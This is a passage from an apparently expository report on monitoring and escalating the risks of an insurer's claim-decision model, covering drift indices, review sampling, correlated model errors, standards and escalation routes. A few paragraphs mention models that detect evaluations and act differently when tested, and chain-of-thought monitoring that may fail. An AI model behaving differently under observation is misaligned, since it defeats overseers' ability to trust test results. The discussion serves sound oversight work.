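| Human factors | How people interact with the system, and whether its outputs are clear and of high quality | Whether staff still read the file before approving a denial |
| Security | Where attackers or misusers could exploit the system | Whether fraudsters have found wording that gets false claims paid |
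| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and guidelines | Whether denial letters give the reasons the law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether the system has wide effects on people's wellbeing | Whether people in one region have given up claiming |

The insurer's main indicator, the rate of wrongful denials, covers only the first row. Compared with the literature, workshop participants focused relatively more on human factors and less on security. Rao and colleagues take this as a possible sign that researchers have neglected human factors.

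Participants said they had no standards to monitor against and often did not know what to measure. They were also unsure what to do once someone had detected an anomaly. Monitoring is also difficult because ground truth, meaning reliable correct answers to compare with a system's outputs, often arrives late, costs too much or never becomes available. The insurer can get it by having staff decide claims again, but a company whose chatbot gives career advice may never learn whether the advice was good.

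Developers of general-purpose models may not know how people use them unless customers pass on the information, and customers often cannot see what data or components are in the model. If the insurer had bought its model, it would have the claim files but know little about the training data, and privacy law might prevent it from sending the files to the supplier. Some participants did not even know which AI services their own staff were using, because employees sometimes asked chatbots work questions through personal accounts.

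Workshop participants also gave several reasons why organisations may monitor poorly. Monitoring costs money, customers may not pay extra for it, and a company that reports its own incidents may harm itself. One participant complained that approval for even low-risk studies of users could take months. Others mentioned Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people are under pressure to improve it. The insurer would have this problem if the head of claims received a bonus for a low rate of wrongful denials and also chose who re-examined the denials.

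Rao and colleagues record questions about how often to monitor, but no answers. One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Others asked whether the calendar or particular events should trigger checks, and another question in the literature is when an organisation can stop re-evaluating a model. Under clause 8.2 of the ISO standard, organisations repeat their risk assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes are proposed or occur. The insurer could apply this sensible rule to monitoring, with a monthly review and an extra one after a model update, a new policy wording or a major storm.

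Rao and colleagues wanted to document difficulties, so they asked participants about gaps and barriers. The resulting catalogue is useful, but it cannot show how common each problem is or how many organisations already monitor well. It also mainly covers generative AI, and some of the difficulties are smaller for a model that only approves or denies claims. Still, it makes NIST's reluctance to prescribe a monitoring method in 2023 easier to defend, since practitioners were still asking for a method two years later.

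### Measuring drift

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, behaviour or performance. ISO/IEC warn that performance can change even if the model does not learn from new data, because the data it receives in use may change. They mention two forms of drift. In data drift, the inputs change, as when the insurer starts to receive more claims for houses. In concept drift, the right answer for the same input changes, as when a court rules that insurers must pay for a kind of damage they used to exclude.

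A common measure of data drift is the population stability index (PSI). The insurer would sort its claims into groups, record each group's share in a baseline period, and compare those expected shares with the actual shares in a later month:

PSI = sum over groups of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The difference and the logarithm are both positive when a group grows and both negative when it shrinks. Every group therefore adds zero or a positive amount, so growth in one cannot cancel out shrinkage in another.

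Suppose 50% of claims in the baseline period were for luggage, 30% for cars and 20% for houses. After a wet autumn, the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%.

Luggage: (0.4 − 0.5) × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.5) = 0.022

Cars: (0.3 − 0.3) × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.3) = 0

Houses: (0.3 − 0.2) × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.2) = 0.041

The total is about 0.06. By convention, a value below 0.1 means little has changed, a value between 0.1 and about 0.25 calls for a closer look, and a higher value indicates a major shift. This rule of thumb comes from credit scoring, where lenders used the index to check whether new applicants still resembled the people whose records they had built a scorecard from. The thresholds are not based on how much harm a given shift would do. NIST's playbook suggests testing for shifts in distribution but does not mention this index or give a warning level.

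In this case the rule would mislead the insurer. Suppose the model wrongly denies 0.2% of luggage claims, 0.5% of car claims and 1.25% of house claims. In the baseline month that makes 20, 30 and 50 wrongful denials, or 100 in all. With the new mix and the same error rates, it makes 16, 30 and 75, or 121 in all. The index is well below the warning level, even though 50% more people are wrongly refused the cost of repairing a home.

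The index is even less sensitive to changes in a rare outcome. The insurer could apply it to the model's decisions instead of the claims, with approvals and denials as the two groups. If denials rose from 10% of claims to 15%, the model would deny 3,000 people a month instead of 2,000, but the index would be only 0.02.

The customary levels are also the same for every sample size. If the insurer compared 100 claims with a large baseline, chance alone would produce an index of 0.06 or more about one time in 20. With 20,000 claims, an index that high would certainly reflect a real change. The insurer would do better to test statistically whether the mix has changed, and then estimate how the change affects wrongful denials.

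The index cannot detect concept drift at any warning level. If a court ruled that insurers must pay for storm damage to garden walls, which the model has always refused, the claims could look exactly as before. The index would then stay at zero even though every such denial would now be wrong. The index can also miss a gradual shift if the insurer compares each month with the previous month instead of a fixed baseline.

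The index is still worth calculating, because the insurer can do it every day for every claim without knowing which decisions were right. However, someone has to re-examine the decisions to find out how many were wrong.

### How many decisions to review

Re-examining all 20,000 claims each month would defeat the purpose of the model, so the insurer needs a sample. A small sample may miss a serious rise in errors or suggest one that has not happened. If n is the number of claims in a random sample and p is the true rate of wrongful denials, the probability of finding at least k errors is:

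P(k or more errors) = sum from i = k to n of C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i claims from n. Suppose the insurer reviews 1,000 claims a month and sets an alarm at 10 errors, to match its 1% tolerance. At the usual error rate of 0.5%, a sample contains five errors on average, and the alarm sounds in about 3% of months. If the true rate doubles to 1%, the average rises to 10, but the alarm sounds in only 54% of months because the other samples contain fewer than 10 errors. The alarm has roughly a one-in-five chance of staying silent for two months in a row, during which the insurer wrongly denies 400 claims.

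The insurer could lower the alarm, which would cause more false ones, or review more decisions:

| Monthly review | Alarm | Chance it sounds at a true rate of 0.5% | Chance it sounds at a true rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 claims | 10 errors | 3% | 54% |
| 1,000 claims | 8 errors | 13% | 78% |
| 2,000 claims | 16 errors | 5% | 84% |
| 200 denials | 16 errors | 4% | 86% |

The last row is by far the most efficient option. Nine out of ten claims in a general sample are approvals, so they cannot be wrongful denials. A sample of 2,000 claims includes about 200 denials, so reviewing 200 denials directly gives roughly the same information about wrongful denials for a tenth of the work. At half an hour per file, that would be 100 hours a month instead of 1,000. The insurer would still need to check approvals separately to learn how much fraud it was paying for.

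Even this review gives only a rough estimate. If the reviewers find 10 errors in 200 denials, the best estimate for the month is 100 wrongful denials, with a 95% confidence interval of about 50 to 180. The review would also often miss a rise to the insurer's warning value of 0.7% of claims, which is 7% of denials. At that rate, reviewers would find 16 or more errors in only about a third of months. To detect the warning value 80% of the time, with a similar rate of false alarms, the insurer would have to review about 900 denials a month. It could instead combine several months' results, but that would use up some of the three months' notice that the warning was supposed to give.

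More frequent checks can reveal a problem sooner, but they can also cause more false alarms. Suppose the insurer splits its 200 monthly reviews into 50 a week and sets a weekly alarm at six errors. If the true error rate is 10%, the alarm has an 86% chance of sounding at least once in four weeks, the same as with the monthly review. The insurer may learn of the problem three weeks earlier, but the chance of at least one false alarm in a month when nothing has changed rises from 4% to 14%. Weekly checks are probably worthwhile if a false alarm takes only a few hours to investigate, and unwise if it stops the model.

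All these figures assume that reviewers recognise every error. If they began to miss one in five, the chance of detecting a true rate of 1% would drop from 86% to about 54%. The insurer can guard against this by having a second person decide some of the reviewed denials without seeing the first reviewer's answer.

Small groups need separate samples. If one ethnic group accounts for 5% of denials, a sample of 200 denials will contain about 10 from that group. If the group's error rate doubled from 5% to 10%, the expected number of errors among those 10 would rise from a half to one, and nobody would notice. The insurer could review more of that group's denials, then give them less weight when it calculates the overall error rate.

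### Signals that metrics miss

Complaints can reveal a concentrated fault that a random sample would miss. Suppose the model misreads invoices from one builder and wrongly denies 15 claims in a small town. A review of one denial in 10 will include one or two of these, too few to show a pattern. If five of the claimants complain and each mentions the builder, a clerk might find the fault in an afternoon.

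The frameworks provide for this kind of evidence. MEASURE 3.3 calls for ways for users and affected communities to report problems and appeal outcomes, and for the organisation to build this feedback into its metrics. Control A.8.3 of the ISO standard covers reports of harm from outside the organisation, while A.3.3 covers concerns about the organisation's own role. ISO/IEC recommend that staff be able to report such concerns confidentially or anonymously, with protection from reprisals. Reports from staff could be valuable at the insurer, because claims handlers may notice, long before the monthly rate moves, that the model is treating some claims strangely.

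The number of complaints or appeals is harder to interpret than their content. If the insurer rewrote its denial letters to explain how to appeal, successful appeals might double without any change in the model. A longer appeal form could reduce them. Rao and colleagues report similar doubts about surveys, which users tend to ignore unless they are unhappy. The insurer should compare appeals with its sampled estimate. If appeals rise while the estimate stays flat, either more people have learned how to appeal or the reviewers are missing something.

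Near misses are errors that someone catches before they do harm. In the earlier example, the model proposed 250 wrong denials a month and staff caught 150. Suppose the model deteriorates and proposes 400, but staff notice that it has become unreliable and catch 300. Wrongful denials, the main indicator, stay at 100, but near misses double. If staff then went back to catching their usual 60%, 160 wrongful denials would get through, which is above the warning value.

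In its playbook chapter on *Manage*, the framework's fourth function, NIST suggests that organisations keep a database of errors, near misses and incidents, with their dates, their severity and the organisation's responses, and that they share errors and near misses with others that run similar systems. The insurer could build most of such a database with little extra work by recording each proposed denial that staff overrule. A fall in near misses could mean that the model had improved or that staff had stopped checking.

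Some harm produces neither complaints nor near misses. If the model underpaid 5,000 car claims a month by $20 each, customers would lose $100,000 a month without a single wrongful denial, and few of them would notice. The literature that Rao and colleagues reviewed describes this as a general problem for incident reporting, because people may not notice harm that is spread over thousands of them. Finding the underpayment would probably require a check designed to look for it.

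A harder problem is that a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Rao and colleagues note that researchers have found models that can sometimes detect an evaluation, which casts doubt on whether those models behave the same way in ordinary use. A conventional claims model that converts a form into a score is unlikely to detect a test, but a language model working as an agent might, for instance if the test claims all had old dates or unusually tidy paperwork. The insurer's monthly review largely avoids the problem because staff choose which denials to check only after the model has decided them, so nothing in a claim could indicate beforehand that someone would check it.

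Reviewing past decisions is much less adequate where a single failure could be catastrophic, so developers of advanced models also try to monitor a model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes out before answering. This has shown early promise, but the reasoning may not stay readable if the model is trained to perform as well as possible. Research that Rao and colleagues quote suggests that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax" by deploying a slightly weaker model, or one that costs more to run, so that they can still monitor it. Developers under pressure from competitors would have an obvious reason not to do this.

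## Recalculating risk as use grows

Suppose the insurer's monitoring works well and shows the same result every month: the model wrongly denies 0.5% of claims, half of what the company tolerates. Meanwhile the insurer wins new customers, and its volume rises from 20,000 claims a month to 400,000. The rate never comes near a threshold, but the number of people harmed grows twentyfold:

wrongful denials = claims × error rate

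100 = 20,000 × 0.005

2,000 = 400,000 × 0.005

The insurer's risk register gives the stop value as both 200 wrongful denials and 1% of claims, which are equal only at 20,000 claims. At 400,000 claims, the 1% limit would allow 4,000 wrongful denials, while the limit of 200 would require an error rate of 0.05% or less, so the insurer has to decide which limit it meant.

If staff would otherwise have decided the extra 380,000 claims and wrongly denied 1% of them, using the model has resulted in 1,900 fewer wrongful denials, and a fixed limit of 200 wrongful denials would send claimants back to a worse process. A threshold on the number of wrongful denials therefore works better as a trigger for someone to reapprove the risk than as an automatic stop. The insurer still needs a threshold, because the managers' acceptance of 100 wrongful denials a month does not extend to 2,000.

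### Safeguards with limited capacity

The case for a hard limit is stronger where a safeguard can handle only so many cases. Suppose the insurer's appeals staff can decide 300 appeals a month, everyone who is wrongly denied appeals, and nobody else does. The safeguard then reaches its limit at:

300 ÷ 0.005 = 60,000 claims a month

At 400,000 claims, 2,000 appeals arrive each month and the backlog grows by 1,700. After six months, 10,200 people are waiting, and the last of them will wait 34 months. The error rate is still 0.5%, but a mistake that staff used to reverse within weeks can now last almost three years. This makes wrongful denials more severe, which raises the risk.

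The real limit is probably lower, because some people appeal against correct decisions. If 5% of rightly refused claimants did so, the appeals staff would reach capacity at about 31,000 claims. The queue would fill later if many wrongly denied people gave up without appealing.

The insurer also needs time to recruit and train appeals staff. If that takes four months and claims grow by 20% a month, the insurer has to start hiring when volume reaches 60,000 ÷ 1.2⁴, or about 29,000 claims. Appeals then fill only about half of the available capacity, so a warning at 90% would come far too late.

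The error rate stays constant only if staff can keep up with the reviews. In the earlier example, staff checked all 2,150 denials that the model proposed each month and caught 60% of the wrong ones. At the new volume, the model proposes 43,000 denials, of which 5,000 are wrong. If staff can check only 10,000 of them, chosen at random, about 4,300 wrongful denials get through, or 1.08% of claims. This exceeds the insurer's tolerance even though the model is no worse. Rao and colleagues list this problem among the barriers to monitoring, noting that human reviewers struggle to keep up as organisations add users or locations.

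The insurer therefore needs thresholds on counts and capacity as well as on rates. With enough checkers to hold the error rate at 0.5%, they would give these readings:

| Threshold | 20,000 claims | 60,000 claims | 400,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share wrongly denied (stop at 1%) | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Number wrongly denied (approve the risk again at 200) | 100 | 300 | 2,000 |
| Appeals as a share of capacity (stop growing at 100%) | 33% | 100% | 667% |

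### What clean tests can rule out

Multiplying a rate by a volume works when the insurer can measure the rate. For a severe failure, such as refusing emergency accommodation to a family whose house has burned down, it may have no failures to count. Suppose it tests the model on 10,000 independent claims and finds no such failure. If the true probability of failure is p, the chance of a clean result in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is a 95% upper bound:

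(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. In medicine this is called the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule when reading reports of operations without complications, and said it was valid for more than 30 patients.

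For the insurer, 10,000 clean tests give an upper bound of 0.03%. That still allows up to 6 severe failures a month at 20,000 claims and 120 at 400,000. The true number may be zero in both cases, but the tests cannot show it. The evidence has to grow in proportion to use:

clean tests needed = 3 × monthly claims ÷ severe failures the insurer would accept a month

The insurer would need 200,000 clean tests to keep the bound at 6 after its growth, and 1.2 million to lower it to 1.

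Small groups need their own calculation. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. If 500 of the insurer's 10,000 tests involve one ethnic group, the upper bound on that group's severe failure rate is 0.6%. If the group makes 5% of the 20,000 monthly claims, or 1,000 claims, it could also suffer up to 6 severe failures a month. The tests therefore don't rule out that every severe failure falls on this group.

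The rule assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If the insurer made its 10,000 test claims by rewording 100 old ones, they might provide little more evidence than 100 tests, and the bound would be nearer 3% than 0.03%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same mathematics to tests in which people try to provoke harmful output from a model. Ruling out a harm rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 trials with no harmful output, well under the 520 prompts in a common test set. But Kaur audited eight test suites and found them several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic harms. Larger suites may not help if a model can detect a test, because thousands of answers may then reflect a single strategy.

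A developer can learn more from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each query would produce a harmful answer, even if the model usually refused. They fitted a curve to the ten riskiest queries in a small test and used it to predict the riskiest query in a much larger set. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, their predictions for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. This is rough, but 900 queries with no harmful answers would have given no warning. The method relies on so few queries that an unusual test set can distort it, and it also assumes that real queries resemble the tests. An insurer whose model scores each claim could similarly record how close each test claim came to being wrongly denied.

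### Many deployers, one model

The same 400,000 claims could instead be split among 20 insurers, each deciding 20,000 a month with a model from the same supplier. Each insurer wrongly denies about 100 claims a month, well within its tolerance. Suppose each also correctly estimates a 5% chance in any month of a fault that raises that number to 400. If the faults were independent, an average of one insurer would be affected each month, and the chance of ten or more being affected in the same month would be roughly one in 90 million. If the fault is in the shared model, it affects all 20 insurers at once, so in 5% of months they wrongly deny a total of 8,000 claims.

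The long-run average is 2,300 wrongful denials a month in both cases. Separate assessments give the correct average but greatly understate the chance of a very bad month. An ombudsman who could easily handle 300 extra complaints about one insurer might be overwhelmed by 6,000.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for this effect. They consider the part of each agent's behaviour that does not correct an error in the system. If σ² is its variance for one agent and ρ is the average correlation between agents, then for N agents:

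variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second stays the same however many agents there are, so the total variance can't fall below it. When Ross and colleagues gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios, this floor was about half the variance of a single model. Pairs of more capable models were more strongly correlated, whether or not they came from the same company.

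They then simulated a market. With accurate information, more model traders kept the price closer to the true value. In another condition, every trader received eight comments saying the displayed value was 25–30% too high and telling them to act on the lower value. When all the traders were models, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. Because the traders were told to act on the false value, the experiment is better evidence of how far agents can move a market by making the same mistake than of how easily misinformation fools them.

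*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, all screened by the vendor pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. Most applicants applied only once, but 4% of those who applied for ten positions were recommended for rejection every time, more than chance would predict. The researchers also ran applicants through models for positions they had not applied for. They estimated that an applicant would need 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. This is the most persuasive of these studies because the decisions affected real people, though it does not establish how many of the rejections were mistaken.

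*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) disputes that relying on one algorithm makes people more likely to be shut out everywhere, but accepts that several algorithms provide better information if each is about as good as the single one. If the 20 insurers' shared model instead made half as many errors as the alternatives, claimants might well be better off with it despite the occasional terrible month.

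A rejected job applicant can try another employer, but someone whose claim for a burned-down house is rejected cannot take it to another insurer. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) proposes training models to reduce the chance that all of them fail the same person, which suits hiring better than insurance claims. For claims, the greater danger is that a shared fault causes more errors than appeals staff, ombudsmen and courts can correct.

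### Whether a second supplier helps

Using different suppliers seems an obvious remedy, but it may provide less protection than the number of suppliers suggests. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, use a standard formula for how many independent forecasters a group is worth:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

In one set of experiments, errors among copies of one small language model had a correlation of 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. That number barely changed between 5 copies and 40. Errors among different small models had a correlation of 0.40, so ten of them would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters.

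*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an even higher correlation among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Across 568 forecasting questions, their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. By the same formula, the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. These models are now old, but newer ones are not necessarily more diverse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one-third by chance. The more accurate models had more similar errors.

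Shared mistakes are a problem for an insurer that cannot hire enough checkers and wants a second model to check the first. When Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models, the graders overstated the accuracy of weaker models because they marked shared mistakes as correct. The insurer could measure the problem by giving the second model old claims that the first had wrongly denied. If the second model also denies most of them, it adds little protection.

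Agents that can see one another's decisions may make correlated errors. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had 168,480 agents, running on 13 models, choose and recommend unfamiliar songs based on titles and lyrics. Some chose independently, while others saw how often earlier agents had recommended each song. Seeing the counts shifted recommendations away from the independent choices about nine times as far as in an earlier experiment with people. When the list was also sorted by popularity, the shift was four times as large as in people. The comparison is loose because the people had listened to different songs and downloaded them.

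Hashemi and colleagues found that more capable models herded less, meaning that they copied one another less. This doesn't necessarily contradict Ross and colleagues, who measured how similarly models reacted when each acted alone. A more capable model could easily copy less and still make the same mistakes as its peers.

Interaction between agents can also cause failures when no agent has given a wrong answer for the others to copy. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) placed agents running on seven leading models in simulated financial crises. The agents were not instructed to cause instability, but 77% of the bank-run episodes and 83% of the debt-rollover episodes ended in failure. In a bank run, each depositor can have a good reason to withdraw money even though the combined withdrawals ruin them all, so a test of one agent would probably miss the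 danger.

### Whether growth triggers a new assessment

The frameworks all provide for reassessment, but none of the provisions below specifies a volume of use at which it is due. Clause 6.3 of ISO/IEC 42001, "Planning of changes", only requires an organisation to plan changes to its AI management system. The insurer could process 20 times as many claims under the same policies and routines without triggering this clause.

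Clause 8.2 is more useful because it requires the insurer to repeat its risk assessment at planned intervals and when there is a significant change. A plan to move from 20,000 claims to 400,000 in one step would surely count as a significant change. But if claims grow by 20% a month, the insurer reaches almost the same volume in 16 months, though no single change looks significant. It might then reassess only at its next planned interval, which the standard lets it choose.

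Clause 8.4 requires a separate assessment of effects on people and society at planned intervals or when someone proposes a significant change, so unplanned growth would not trigger it. The accompanying guidance suggests reassessing after significant changes in a system's purpose, context, complexity, automation or data. It does not mention volume, though the list is explicitly incomplete. Clause 8.1 requires the organisation to monitor whether its controls are effective, so an auditor could still object if the appeals process had stopped working, but by then claimants would already be waiting.

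NIST's playbook, under MANAGE 1.2, advises organisations to review their risk tolerances regularly and recalibrate them using monitoring data. Whether this catches the effects of growing use depends on what the monitoring measures. The insurer's error rate is 0.5% at both volumes, so a monthly report containing only that figure would give nobody a reason to reconsider. Adding the number of wrongful denials and the length of the appeals queue would make the need for a review obvious.

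Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, and must be reassessed after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Even if the Act's high-risk rules applied to the insurer, growth alone would almost certainly not count as one, because the same model would be doing the same job. The insurer's response to growth might count, for instance if it removed human checks that the Act required. Article 9 also requires regular reviews of risk management, but does not set a level of use that triggers an earlier review.

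The Act takes scale into account for general-purpose models. When the Commission decides whether such a model poses systemic risk, it can consider the number of users, and the Act presumes a high impact on the internal market once the model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Act sets no equivalent threshold for a claims model.

The insurer can fill this gap by reassessing the risk whenever volume has doubled since the last assessment. The reviews would then fall at 40,000, 80,000, 160,000 and 320,000 claims, the first coming before the appeals staff reach their limit at 60,000. This rule would not reveal that 19 other insurers had bought the same model. Only the supplier is likely to know that, so the insurer would have to ask for the information in its contract.

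## Escalating a worsening risk to those who can decide

Suppose the insurer's reviewers re-examine 200 of the month's 2,000 denials and find 14 errors. That suggests about 140 wrongful denials, which is the warning value. The analyst who adds up the results can see the problem but has no authority to act on it. Escalation means passing a worsening risk to people who have that authority.

Under the insurer's risk register, the warning must go from the analyst to the head of claims and, if the rate keeps rising, to the chief operating officer, who can stop the model from denying claims. The warning should also reach the board if fixing the problem would mean exceeding the tolerance for a while. It can stall at any of these points. For example, the analyst may bury it in a long report, or the head of claims may wait for another month's figures.

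### Who has to know and who may decide

Under GOVERN 2.1, NIST expects an organisation to document roles, responsibilities and lines of communication for AI risk, and to make them clear to individuals and teams throughout the organisation. GOVERN 2.3 makes executives responsible for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI. Together they describe a reporting line that ends with an executive, but they don't specify who can stop a system or how soon a warning must arrive. The insurer could probably satisfy GOVERN 2.1 on paper with an organisation chart. A better test would be whether the analyst knows whom to call at six o'clock on a Friday evening.

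Clause 5.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 is similar but binding on certified organisations. It requires top management to assign and communicate the responsibilities and authorities for relevant roles, but specifies only two. These are ensuring that the management system conforms to the standard and reporting on its performance to top management. Neither includes authority over an AI system. A certified insurer could have a compliance manager who correctly reports every month that a model is getting worse but has no authority to intervene.

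The definition of top management creates another gap. Top management normally means the people who direct the whole organisation, but if the management system covers only part of the organisation, it means those who direct that part. An insurer that certified only its claims department could therefore treat the head of claims as top management. The reports that clause 5.3 requires could then go no higher than the person whose model is in question.

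Control A.3.3, the process for reporting concerns, can let staff bypass such a person. In their guidance, ISO/IEC recommend qualified staff with powers to investigate and resolve concerns, timely escalation to management, and a response within an appropriate time. A claims handler who thought the head of claims was holding back a warning could use this process. However, an organisation that adopts the control does not have to follow the guidance or justify departing from it.

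ISO/IEC 38507, *Governance implications of the use of artificial intelligence by organizations* (2022), offers guidance to members of an organisation's governing body, such as its board, on enabling and governing the use of AI. Executives and outside specialists are a secondary audience. ISO/IEC 42001 refers readers to it for help in deciding how much risk an organisation is willing to pursue or retain. Setting that limit is a sensible job for a board, which cannot examine every warning but can insist that executives tell it when they want to exceed the limit. Because 38507 is only guidance, an auditor could not fault the insurer's board for not reading it.

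### What a management review can catch

Clause 9.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires top management to review the AI management system at planned intervals. The review must cover:

- the status of actions from earlier reviews
- relevant changes in internal and external issues, and in what interested parties need and expect
- trends in nonconformities and corrective actions, in monitoring results and in audit results
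- opportunities for continual improvement

The results must include decisions on those opportunities and on any need to change the management system, and the organisation must keep evidence of them. The insurer's executives could meet this requirement by deciding to hire more reviewers, without deciding whether the claims model should keep running.

A yearly review would fit the words "planned intervals" but is far too slow for some faults. Suppose a software update makes the model misread a common form, which adds 30 wrongful denials a day to the usual three or so. The insurer would reach its monthly stop value of 200 in six days. The harm depends on how long people wait for a decision:

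extra wrongful denials = extra wrongful denials a day × days until someone acts

If a fault is equally likely to start on any day, the average wait for the next meeting is half the interval between meetings. Assuming that someone notices the fault at once, the insurer could expect roughly this:

| Who decides | Average wait | Extra wrongful denials |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly management review | 6 months | 5,500 |
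| Quarterly risk committee | 6½ weeks | 1,400 |
| Monthly claims meeting | 15 days | 450 |
| Named person with a one-day deadline | 1 day at most | 30 at most |

Delays also add up when one committee has to refer a problem to another. A warning could easily take two months to get through a monthly meeting and then a quarterly committee.

Clause 9.3 is about the management system rather than emergencies, so it would be unfair to call this a defect. Clause 10.2 requires an organisation to react when it fails a requirement, but sets no deadline. A periodic review is a good way to find slow problems, such as a rate that has risen by 0.05 percentage points a month or a team that keeps missing its deadlines. An organisation can also use the review to check whether its urgent route works.

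### An urgent route

When a fault worsens within days, the insurer needs a way to get a decision without waiting for a scheduled meeting. One named person should be able to decide, because a committee may be unable to meet at short notice and its members may each assume that someone else will act. The insurer has already given this authority to the chief operating officer. A deputy needs the same authority and should be able to use it without first reaching the chief operating officer.

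The deadline can come from the limit. In a normal month the insurer wrongly denies 100 claims, so it has room for 100 more before it reaches 200:

time to decide = (room left ÷ extra wrongful denials a day) − time to detect and confirm the fault

The monthly review is no use here, but a daily count of denials would reveal the fault quickly. Denials would rise from about 67 a day to 97, and they normally vary by only about eight either way. The analyst could then have staff re-examine 50 of that day's denials, of which about 17 would be wrong, compared with two or three on a normal day. If detection and confirmation take two days, the time left is (100 ÷ 30) − 2, or 1.3 days. A 24-hour deadline for the decision would leave about eight hours to carry it out.

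The insurer also has to settle in advance what happens if the deadline passes without a decision, because the harms of each option are easier to compare before an emergency than during one. Without a default action, the model keeps running, so an executive can keep it in service by not responding. By default, the model could stop denying claims and staff could decide those cases until someone with authority orders otherwise. If the alarm turned out to be false, some claimants would wait longer for an answer, which is a much smaller harm than 30 wrongful denials a day. A hospital might need to leave a system that monitors patients for heart failure running by default, because switching it off could be more dangerous than tolerating its errors.

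A company that buys its model needs an escalation route that includes its supplier. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a report on a May 2026 meeting about "SI" (super intelligence) incidents. Its areas for future work include clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users, and updating NIST's guidelines on incident response. Until NIST does this work, the insurer would be wise to put a named contact and a response time in its supplier contract.

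### Combining systems into a risk class

A company with several models can face an unacceptable total risk even when each model is within its own limit, and the people responsible for individual models have no reason to notice.

NIST's guidance on technology risk across an enterprise, *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (2023), describes how to combine the figures. It covers areas such as cybersecurity, privacy and supply chains, and NIST notes in it that AI increasingly adds to enterprise risk. A draft revision, SP 800-221r1 (Witte, 2026), was issued in October 2026 and is open for comment until 7 December. It keeps the emphasis on using risk registers as input to a profile of the whole enterprise's risks. According to NIST, it also adds material on risk culture and risk capacity, and recognises several ways to quantify risk within each area and across all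 of them.

In the 2023 edition, each system has its own risk register. Managers combine the registers of a department's systems into a department register, then combine the department registers into an enterprise risk register. Senior executives select and rank the most important risks in that register to form the enterprise risk profile. At each stage, managers normalise the entries by putting them on the same scale, removing duplicates and finding out why two teams have treated the same risk differently. For example, if one team counts wrongful denials per month and another per quarter, their figures can't be meaningfully added.

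NIST observes that the combined risk of several systems may be too great even when each team has followed its instructions. Two of the suggested methods could hide this problem if a manager applied them mechanically. One lets managers leave out risks too small for the next register, which could remove every system that is within its limit. The other is a three-point estimate, in which the combined entry shows the lowest value, the highest value and the mean of the others. If four systems each make 110 wrongful decisions, all three points are 110, though the company has made 440. A three-point estimate is suitable for combining several opinions about one risk, but harms to different people have to be added together.

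The combined risk also needs an owner. NIST recommends someone at the level of the whole organisation who is accountable for the risk and has the authority to manage it. The head of claims would be a poor choice if the class included systems in other departments, because those departments could ignore the head's instructions.

NIST leaves immediate escalation to an organisation's incident response process rather than to these registers. The insurer should send a daily alarm straight to the chief operating officer and record it in the registers afterwards.

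### Four systems within their limits

Suppose a larger insurer uses four models, which decide on claims, applications, cancellations and refunds. Each has a limit of 150 wrongful decisions a month and currently makes 110. The board has also set a monthly limit of 400 for all four combined.

4 × 110 = 440

No system has exceeded its own limit, but the class as a whole has exceeded its limit by 40 wrongful decisions. The limits were inconsistent from the start, because four systems could each make 150 wrongful decisions, 600 in total, without triggering a system-level response.

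Before choosing a remedy, the board should ask how reliable the estimate of 440 is. If each 110 comes from re-examining 200 of 2,000 decisions, the 95% confidence interval for the total is about 320 to 560, so the true total may well be under 400. The board should therefore decide, before it sees the results, whether the best estimate is enough to trigger a response. Otherwise, anyone who dislikes the result can demand another month of data.

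Suppose the best estimate does count. Extra checking would cost $50 for each wrongful refund decision it prevents, $100 for claims, $150 for applications and $300 for cancellations. The board could consider these options:

| Choice | Wrongful decisions a month | Cost or drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce each system's errors by 10 | 400 | $6,000 a month |
| Reduce refund errors by 40 | 400 | $2,000 a month, but the most serious errors remain |
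| Reduce cancellation errors by 40 | 400 | $12,000 a month |
| Stop the cancellation model | 330, plus errors by staff | Fails if staff make more than 70 errors |
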